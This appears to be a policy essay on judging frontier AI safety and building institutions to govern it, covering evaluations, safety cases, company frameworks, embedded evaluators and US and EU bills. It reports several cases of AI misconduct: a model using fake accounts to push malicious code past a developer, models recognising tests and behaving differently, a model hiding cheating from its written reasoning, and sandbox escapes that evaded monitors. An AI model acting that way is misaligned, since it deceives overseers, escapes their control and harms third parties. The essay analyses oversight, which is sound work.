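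Institutions can therefore make use of quiet periods, but they usually need a shock before they act on the hardest questions. That weakens the case for a long pause meant only to let governments catch up, because a halt that prevented new incidents might also remove the pressure to legislate. It also supports using the months after a shock like the one in July, while politicians are paying attention. California's experts had a defined task and a governor waiting for their report, whereas Sanders' pause had no set length and no test for ending it.

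## How would anyone know that a system is safe enough to release?

A pause until AI is safe can end only if someone can tell that it is safe. Researchers can test what a system can do and how it behaves, and they can inspect its internal workings. They can combine the results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a stated setting. Developers already use all of these methods to decide whether to release a system, but each becomes less reliable as models become more capable.

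### What the evidence can establish

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure how much harm a model could do if it, or somebody using it, tried. Evaluators might have it attack a simulated network or help volunteers plan work on a virus. Failure is reassuring if the evaluators drew out the model's full ability, because a model that can't break into a weak network is unlikely to break into a strong one. But when a model succeeds, the test doesn't show how much more it could do. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgement also relied on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

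Behavioural tests show what a model does when it has a choice. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and left it connected to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

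No number of successful trials can prove that a model has no faults. If a model behaves well in n independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than about 3/n of the time. So 300 trials without misbehavior suggest a rate below about 1%, and showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million. These estimates hold only if the trials resemble real use.

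Researchers inspect a model by measuring activity inside its network and linking patterns to particular ideas, such as the idea that somebody is testing it. This could expose a model whose written reasoning leaves out its real motives, and an alarming pattern is a good reason to stop. But researchers mostly find what they already know how to look for, and nobody can yet fully explain how a large model reaches a decision, so finding no alarming pattern is only mildly reassuring.

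Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. A safety case for an AI model has to consider the setting, because the same model can be safe with some users and dangerous with others. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone, with safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. It offers Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, only to people and organisations it has vetted, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

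Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* contains a safety case about misaligned models that rests on eight claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. Anthropic gives four arguments for this claim, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training deliberately designed to go wrong, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. It says two of these arguments make hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely", so the conclusion depends on the arguments combined.

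Combining several arguments for safety works only if they are fairly independent. Suppose someone starts with a 50% suspicion of hidden misalignment, and each argument cuts the odds of it to a third. Four independent arguments would reduce the chance to about 1%. If all four shared a blind spot, such as failing to notice that models recognise tests, they might count for no more than one argument, which would leave the chance at 25%.

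A written case also gives outsiders something to check. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it agreed that a catastrophe from automated research was very unlikely but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its conclusion on later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any major field. This evidence would have come too late if the model had been dangerous.

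### How companies turn evidence into a decision

The leading developers have written safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds and specify what the company will do when a model crosses one. Anthropic's used to be the strictest. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the framework matched each level of capability with required safeguards, and that the company promised to pause development if it could not provide them. According to Semafor, Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026.

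The company cited competition, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer). The new policy kept a narrower promise to delay. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July and has a separate appendix of commitments about competitors.

| Framework | When the company would hold back | Who decides | Allowance for rivals |
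|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3 (February 2026) | If it leads the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant | Company leaders | The promise to delay applies only while Anthropic is ahead |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | No release of a model with "High" capability without sufficient safeguards; no further development at "Critical" until it has defined adequate ones | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | It may loosen safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them |
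| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | No general release of a model that reaches a critical capability level until its safety case is adequate | An internal governance body | Its compliance may depend on whether others adopt similar rules |

OpenAI's promise is the firmest of these, and its exception applies only if the company confirms what the rival has done, publicly announces the change, judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than the rival. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met those conditions and whether its safeguards are "sufficient". In all three frameworks, the people who decide work for a company that earns money from the release. The exceptions for rivals also weaken the promises most when the race is close, which is when a company is most tempted to neglect safety.

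Holden Karnofsky, who argued for Anthropic's change, thinks that making such specific commitments was a mistake and that published goals work better. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of trust and asks how far the company broke its promises. Karnofsky has a point, since a threshold written years in advance can easily turn out to be wrong. But a government could hardly rely on a release rule that the company can rewrite. A company can also hold models back without having promised to. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models on November 30.

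### The numbers for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, shows how much judgement it takes to get from a test result to a decision. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help somebody with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

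Anthropic tested how close Mythos 5.2 came to CB-2 by having people use it on two demanding research tasks, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Participants who said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model | 27 of 32 |
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the work without it | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 |
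| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |

Fifteen eight-hour days is 120 hours, 7.5 times the 16 hours participants were asked about. By that measure, the model helped nearly twice as much as its predecessor. Yet none of the plans looked practical. Anthropic found that the model was very good at searching the literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. It concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

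Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but fairly asks what higher score would have changed it. If Anthropic had announced beforehand that a feasibility score of, say, 6 would meet the threshold, anyone could have checked the outcome. Without such a figure, the company interprets the results after seeing them.

Its threshold for AI research does have a figure, but the decision was still disputed. A model meets the threshold when AI assistance doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR put the recent pace at Anthropic at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. On those figures, AI alone would multiply the pace by about 1.7, or by 2.4 at the top of the interval, so the threshold may or may not have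 been met.

Anthropic wrote in its assessment of Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day later the company told investors it had met the threshold, judging by its overall progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's direction. But a company should be able to tell quickly when it has crossed a threshold meant as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold on July 15, almost four months earlier, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low at the time.

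### Models that recognise tests

Every behavioural test relies on the model acting as it would elsewhere. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on an AISI study, AISI found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real tasks, but never when it thinks it is being tested. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation runs, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 0.4% of runs and underestimate the problem 25-fold. This is a worst case, because a model can suspect a test without changing what it does. A model that was equally suspicious in ordinary use might also behave equally well there. Evaluators therefore need to know how much suspicion changes behaviour, which the 96% figure doesn't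 measure.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that Anthropic has not published a good estimate of that effect for Mythos 5.2. When the company inspected the model's internal activity during automated audits, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. They did not show whether that awareness made the model's choices better or worse. One way to find out is to suppress the internal signs of awareness and run the test again. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and misbehaviour rose somewhat.

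XenoSpectrum reports that models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better when researchers studied July's incident, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognized they were being tested.

Models can also mistake reality for a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model thought the victims were simulated. They are right, because a model that can reach this belief through bad reasoning during a test could do the same after release.

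OpenAI also finds that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Besides testing them, it monitors them during training and internal use and sends AI agents to look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Monitoring real work avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it is becoming harder too, because a model's written reasoning tells a monitor less when the model can work out more silently. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the previous best model, the figure was about six minutes.

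AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. A monitor watched the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model showed less tendency to escape in Anthropic's own tests. Both results can be true, because a model can try to escape less often while getting better at it.

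Monitors still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

Testing dangerous models also requires a safe environment. After the July incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for several weeks while it restricted internet access and added live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

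### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work within an AI company, with access much like an employee's. In September Amodei proposed that every frontier company bring them in to check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training processes as well as its finished models.

Evaluators' access to training matters because a company can choose which model to submit for testing. If a dangerous model had a 10% chance of passing, a company that trained ten such models would have a 65% chance that at least one passed. An evaluator who saw only that model would not know about the other nine.

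Training records also show what a developer rewarded and punished. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, and the model learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. Someone who tested only the finished model might conclude from its reasoning that it didn't cheat, but the training records would show the penalty.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators station in banks. An American bank cannot legally send these supervisors away, and their agencies can fine it or order it to change its practices. METR has no such powers. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR also has too few staff and too little independence, since Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares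 a research centre with some of them.

Gyges is right that this is not yet supervision in the banking sense. But legal powers don't guarantee effective supervision either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. They had seen many of its problems but acted too slowly.

Anthropic has since started to put the idea into practice. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, it announced employee-like access for a team from METR and said it was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received workspace and company equipment.

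It is less clear how freely outside evaluators can publish their findings. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that they could do so without Anthropic's editorial control, though Anthropic kept the right to redact some sensitive information. In November, Anthropic used a similar right to remove most of the key evidence from METR's eleven-week study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That concern is legitimate, because publishing research secrets could speed up the race that evaluators are meant to make safer.

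The access has already exposed an important difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic added in the private version, which METR read, that it was plausible the company did exceed that factor. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public would probably not have learned how close the company was without somebody inside. But METR could only report the discrepancy. Amodei now wants a law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company.

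### From weaker systems to superintelligence

A developer can argue that a system is safe because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, because safeguards would stop it if it tried, or because it can be trusted not to try. Today's safety cases rely heavily on the first argument. In its August case, Anthropic first claims that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, and METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

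Nobody could say that a superintelligence is safe enough to release. Its developers would have to show either that their safeguards could contain a system smarter than the people who designed them, or that the system could be trusted. Good behaviour in weaker models is little evidence of how a stronger system would act if it could seize power, because models with no realistic chance of doing so have never had to decide whether to try. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if the first real test failed, there might be no chance to run another.

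The best way to know is to increase capability in small steps. If each model is only slightly more capable than the one before, most of what researchers learned about the old model should apply to the new one. Anthropic tried to apply this idea in a 2025 safety case. It argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that this conclusion also covered future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

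Aviation shows both the appeal and the danger of this approach. Regulators don't have to examine every new version of an aircraft from scratch. But they approved Boeing's 737 MAX as a variant of an older plane, and a new flight-control system then contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

Small risks also add up. If each step from one model to the next carries a 2% chance of a serious unnoticed mistake, the chance of at least one in 20 steps is about one in three. Researchers can lower that figure by catching mistakes while models are still weak enough to correct. They would have less opportunity to do so if abilities changed suddenly as models grew, a possibility that Anthropic's August report lists among the limitations of its safety case.

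Evidence from today's models can therefore justify a modest next step or show that a safety method doesn't work, but it cannot justify approving superintelligence in advance. A government relying on such evidence would have to keep the steps small and pause after each one for long enough to study the result, which is difficult if AI is rapidly building its own successors.

### How much risk is acceptable?

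Even excellent evidence would leave some risk, and people who want AI to be safe disagree enormously about how much to accept.

| Author | Acceptable risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Bostrom, in his main example | About 19%, counting only people alive today |
| Binder's model, which counts future generations | About 1% |
| Haggstrom | Doubts that many people would accept even 1% |
| Amodei | "Very small", with no figure |
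| Lifland | Very small, and researchers must be highly confident of it |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No launch with present methods |

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince him. Evan Hubinger, one of the company's safety leads, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Nolan's article. His estimate covers the whole industry, so he can hold it and still think that Anthropic's work reduces the danger. Even so, it is far above what most people would call very small.

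Other industries set much stricter limits for much smaller disasters. American nuclear regulators aim to keep serious core damage below once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. They can calculate these risks because they know how often pumps, valves and engines fail. AI researchers have no comparable data on misaligned models. In September Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain. Without agreed figures for these ratings, a government can't tell whether "low" would meet its standard.

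A risk limit for each model would not be enough either. If every release carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, 20 releases would carry a combined risk of about 18%. To keep the total below 1%, a regulator could allow each of the 20 a risk of only about 0.05%. Nobody can measure a risk that small by trial and error, because each trial would be a release.

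## What would institutions need to have in place?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement asking for a ban on building superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported it. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the political strategist Steve Bannon among the early supporters.

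The organisers did not say who would measure either condition or what result would be enough. Scientific opinion clearly falls short for now. When Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, 38% to 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

Consensus is much harder to define. If the threshold were 90%, and 15% of researchers believed that no evidence could ever show superintelligence to be safe, the prohibition would be permanent. With a threshold of 80%, it would end only if 94% of the remaining researchers were satisfied. Somebody would also have to decide who gets a vote. Employees of AI companies know the systems best, but many own shares in those companies.

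A formal consensus can take decades. The United Nations' climate panel reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate in 1995 and did not call that influence unequivocal until 2021. AI researchers would also have to agree about a system nobody had yet run, whereas climate scientists were explaining something already happening.

The closest equivalent for AI is the UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which warned in September 2026 that current safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). Governments could ask this panel whether the risk from a particular planned system was below, say, 1%, and decide in advance what majority of its members must agree. Without some arrangement like that, no government could prove that it had met the condition. The vagueness was politically useful, though, because Hinton and Bannon would probably not have agreed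 on the details of a law.

### Duties to disclose and powers to stop

More detailed proposals call for specific laws and agencies, which are easier to check. The most basic requirement is legal authority over the companies. It matters whether that authority lets officials stop a model or only learn about it, and most American law on frontier AI deals with disclosure.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
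|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |

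The European Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

Amodei explains that safety advocates, including Anthropic, focused on transparency because few policymakers would accept anything stricter while AI's effects were still hard to see. Disclosure can also lead to stronger rules by showing legislators what is happening. But the sponsors of the three state laws no longer think disclosure is enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) write that AI will probably advance faster than governments can act. They ask AI companies to negotiate limits on their own pace, with outsiders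 checking that they comply.

In early December, Congress had three serious proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing advanced models. The SAFE AI Act would set government standards and place government evaluators inside companies to test models before even internal use. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of AI research.

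The SAFE AI Act is therefore the only one of the three that directly addresses companies using an unreleased model to build its successor. Its weakness is that, although the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, most of the other measures would start after 18 months. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow 32-fold in that period. For much of that time, the government could halt a model but might not have the inspectors to know when it should.

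In September, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems that show listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. Inspectors could check for the listed traits before a company finishes building a superintelligence. However, a badly chosen list could ban useful software or miss a new route to superintelligence.

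Any power to block also needs a threshold. Anthropic suggested one in a confidential draft bill that Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

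He has a point, because the draft set a figure for the size of the harm but none for its probability, which matters just as much. If a model had a 5% chance of causing a million deaths within two years, the expected toll would be 50,000 deaths, but a company's lawyers could argue that a 5% chance over two years is not imminent.

Six weeks later, Amodei proposed a broader power in his five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports them as follows:

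- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would test every frontier model.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

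Under the testing principle, the government could block releases and internal training that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". The principle covers far more than the October draft, but officials would still have to decide which risks are unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

Whether a regulator must approve models before release or can only block them determines what happens to the models it hasn't examined. Suppose companies submit ten models a year and the regulator has enough staff to examine six. The other four have to wait if models need approval, but go on sale unexamined if the regulator can only block them. Requiring approval is safer when staff are scarce, but it also lets opponents of AI stop it by cutting the regulator's budget. A regulator could show that it was ready by approving some models and refusing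 others, and giving reasons that a court could review.

Stopping a model must also be technically possible. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies. Neither the company nor the department could recall a model that people had already downloaded, so the decision to release a model's files needs the strictest approval process.

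### Inspectors and incident reports

OpenAI's proposal for regulation would make CAISI the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models and measuring recursive self-improvement. A critique from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the obligations listed in the proposal have to be met in sequence, with prerequisites that OpenAI left unstated. Readiness in general also has to be built in sequence. For example, a rule that models must pass a test is useless until somebody has designed the test and trained people to run it.

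The bills differ on who those people should be. The SAFE AI Act relies on government staff, while the other two use independent verification organisations. Anthropic's October draft would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That rule does not remove the conflict of interest, because an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed.

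Anthropic had recognised the problem in June. In its earlier framework, it called for evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and for a system of ratings and assignments to stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Good evidence that this kind of system helps comes from Gujarat, India, where Esther Duflo and other economists tested one on pollution audits. Factories there had been choosing and paying their own auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

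A government could test its evaluators' skill by giving them models with planted flaws. Evaluators who found eight in ten would have only about a 51% chance of catching every flaw in a dangerous model with three separate flaws. The pass mark would therefore have to be high, and the planted flaws would have to be as subtle as real ones.

Incident reports can reveal what tests miss, but a deadline helps only once a company knows that something has happened. In July, OpenAI found evidence of its agents' responsibility a week after the attack on Hugging Face had peaked. Counting from that discovery, New York's 72 hours would have run out on July 23 and California's 15 days on August 4. The definition matters too. California's law treats loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt in July. (A separate category, for models that deceive their developers,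 might have covered the case.)

A better reporting system would include near misses. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and they usually escape penalties if the mistake was unintentional. Evaluators embedded in AI companies could check whether the companies report honestly. If they found ten serious incidents at a company that had reported seven, the public would know that the company had left out three of them.

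### Liability and stolen models

Inspectors cannot watch everything, so some proposals would use legal liability to discourage carelessness. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft Senate negotiators discussed in September would have imposed a duty of care. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm.

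A victim who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the developer was careless, using evidence the developer holds. Readiness would mean that a company like Hugging Face could recover its losses without reconstructing its attacker's research programme.

The developer would also need to be able to pay. If a company worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion in damage, its owners could lose at most a tenth of that amount. The nuclear industry has the same problem, and Congress requires American reactor operators to carry insurance and, after an accident, to contribute to a shared fund of roughly $16 billion. AI developers could do something similar. But liability makes companies pay only after the damage is done, so it does little to prevent a catastrophe that would leave no courts or nobody to sue.

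A thief who copies a model's weights can evade all these rules by removing the model's safeguards and running it where no inspector will look. Suppose five companies have models of similar power, and each faces a 10% chance of theft in a given year. The chance that at least one loses its model is 41%, so good security at one company offers the public limited protection.

Outsiders can measure security fairly well by hiring skilled attackers to try to steal a model's weights. In 2024 the research organisation RAND described five levels of protection, the highest meant to withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. A model that could shift the balance of power between countries would need that level. Anthropic does not appear to have reached it yet. Stanton reports that the company delayed training its next model from November to January, partly to improve the security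 of its weights, though Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay.

### Checks on power and replacements for wages

A country could meet all of the conditions so far and still have a president who uses obedient AI to spy on opponents. Some of the conditions could make such spying easier, because a government that keeps a model off the market might use it in secret.

In his June essay, Amodei recommended limits on the domestic use of autonomous weapons, tighter privacy law, restrictions on data brokers and safeguards on the government's own use of AI. Ojha adds in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei also wanted citizens to have a right to use AI in their dealings with the state. These are sensible goals, but most are hard to measure. A more direct test would be whether any one person, in the company or the government, could secretly redirect the system. American nuclear missile crews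 follow a two-person rule so that no one can act alone. Inspectors could have a senior engineer and a senior official each try to give the AI an illegal order, then see whether anyone else noticed.

The three federal bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, focus on dangerous models. They would do much less to stop a dangerous government from misusing a safe model, so safeguards against government misuse are one of the least developed parts of institutional readiness.

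Superintelligence could also do most paid work. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists Anthropic's proposals for people who lose income, including capital accounts, which would give them a stake in investments, and wage insurance. Suppose a worker loses an $80,000 job and finds one that pays $50,000. Insurance covering half the difference would pay $15,000 a year. That would ease the transition to new jobs, but it wouldn't help anyone who couldn't find one.

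A country could test its preparations by checking whether it could pay a fifth of its workers within a month of their losing their jobs. When unemployment in the United States jumped to nearly 15% in April 2020, claims overwhelmed many state computer systems and people waited weeks for money. Funding would also be a problem, because most federal revenue comes from taxes on personal income and payrolls, which would shrink just as more people needed help. A government that expected AI to replace wages would need to tax AI profits or own part of the AI companies before wages fell.

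In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects human-level AI to arrive some years before superintelligence. He fears that mass unemployment, international tension and bewildered officials would leave governments unable to make sound decisions just when they faced the most important ones. If he is right, supporting displaced workers would also help protect the institutions that must make decisions about superintelligence.

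Leicht also warns against writing detailed policy for superintelligence now, but training inspectors or repairing a benefits system would be useful whatever form AI took. If recursive self-improvement moves quickly, governments will not have the several-year interval he assumes.

### What would count as public consent?

The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* says companies are pursuing superintelligence without "broad public consent". *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* reports that in polling by the statement's organizers, 64% of respondents agreed with its position and 5% favored the status quo. This is strong evidence that few people have consented to the present course.

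The poll does not show what people would accept instead. Almost anyone can agree that a dangerous technology should wait until it is safe when the question mentions no downside to waiting. Pollsters would learn more by asking people to choose between superintelligence in five years with a 5% chance of catastrophe and superintelligence in fifteen years with a 1% chance, and by telling them how many people might die of curable diseases in the meantime. They would also need to specify who would own the system, since people might accept a risk for shared benefits that they would refuse for a company's profits.

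Ireland combined informed discussion with a binding vote. In 2016 and 2017, a citizens' assembly of 99 people chosen largely at random heard evidence on abortion and recommended changing the law. In a 2018 referendum, about two-thirds of voters approved the change. A country could do the same before approving superintelligence, if it fixed the wording of the question and the share of votes needed to pass beforehand. But even a unanimous vote in the United States would represent only about 4% of the people a failed launch would kill, because the deaths would be worldwide.

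### How the proposals compare

A coalition of civil-society groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and Common Cause, also set out minimum conditions in a September letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent evaluation, and freedom for states to go further.

| Proposal | Conditions | Who judges | Can anyone measure them? | Met by December 2026? |
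|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 superintelligence statement | Scientific consensus on safety; strong public buy-in | Nobody named | Not as written | No |
| Aguirre's September demands | Licences before development and release; liability; a halt to recursive self-improvement | National governments | Mostly, but a "guarantee" of safety has no agreed standard | Only small parts |
| ARI's coalition letter | Binding government standards; independent evaluation; strong state laws kept | Congress and regulators | Yes, largely by reading the law | State laws survive; federal standards do not exist |
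| State sponsors' pacing framework | Safety progress clearly ahead of capabilities | Companies, with outside verifiers | No agreed measure of safety progress | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluation; no model that the regulator finds too dangerous | Commerce Department | Partly, without binding safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Commerce Department | Yes, once it writes the criteria | Not law |
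| SAFE AI Act | Government standards before internal use or release; limits on growth | Commerce Department | Yes, once it writes the standards | Discussion draft |
| Amodei's five principles | Risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit and pacing | Government and licensed testers | Partly, since "unacceptable" risk is undefined | Anthropic follows some voluntarily |

The conditions that matter most for readiness are the hardest to measure. It is easy to check whether a licensing law exists, but harder to check whether the people granting licences can recognise a dangerous system. The federal bills mostly leave an agency to set the standard for what counts as dangerous later. This is reasonable for a fast-moving technology, but it means institutions would still have work to do after a bill passed.

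### Who should decide?

Developers know the most about their systems and can act fastest, which is why Bores and colleagues turned to them. But they also profit from a favorable decision. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Senator Adam Schiff (2026), who wrote the MONITOR Act, says in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress failed on social media by letting companies regulate themselves, and he wants independent monitors inside AI companies.

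A national regulator can compel companies to obey, but those companies may capture it. A company can capture a regulator by weakening the rules, as critics accuse Anthropic of attempting with its October draft, or by supporting rules so expensive that smaller competitors cannot comply. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. The original FRONTIER Act tried to limit the burden on smaller firms by varying its requirements with developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

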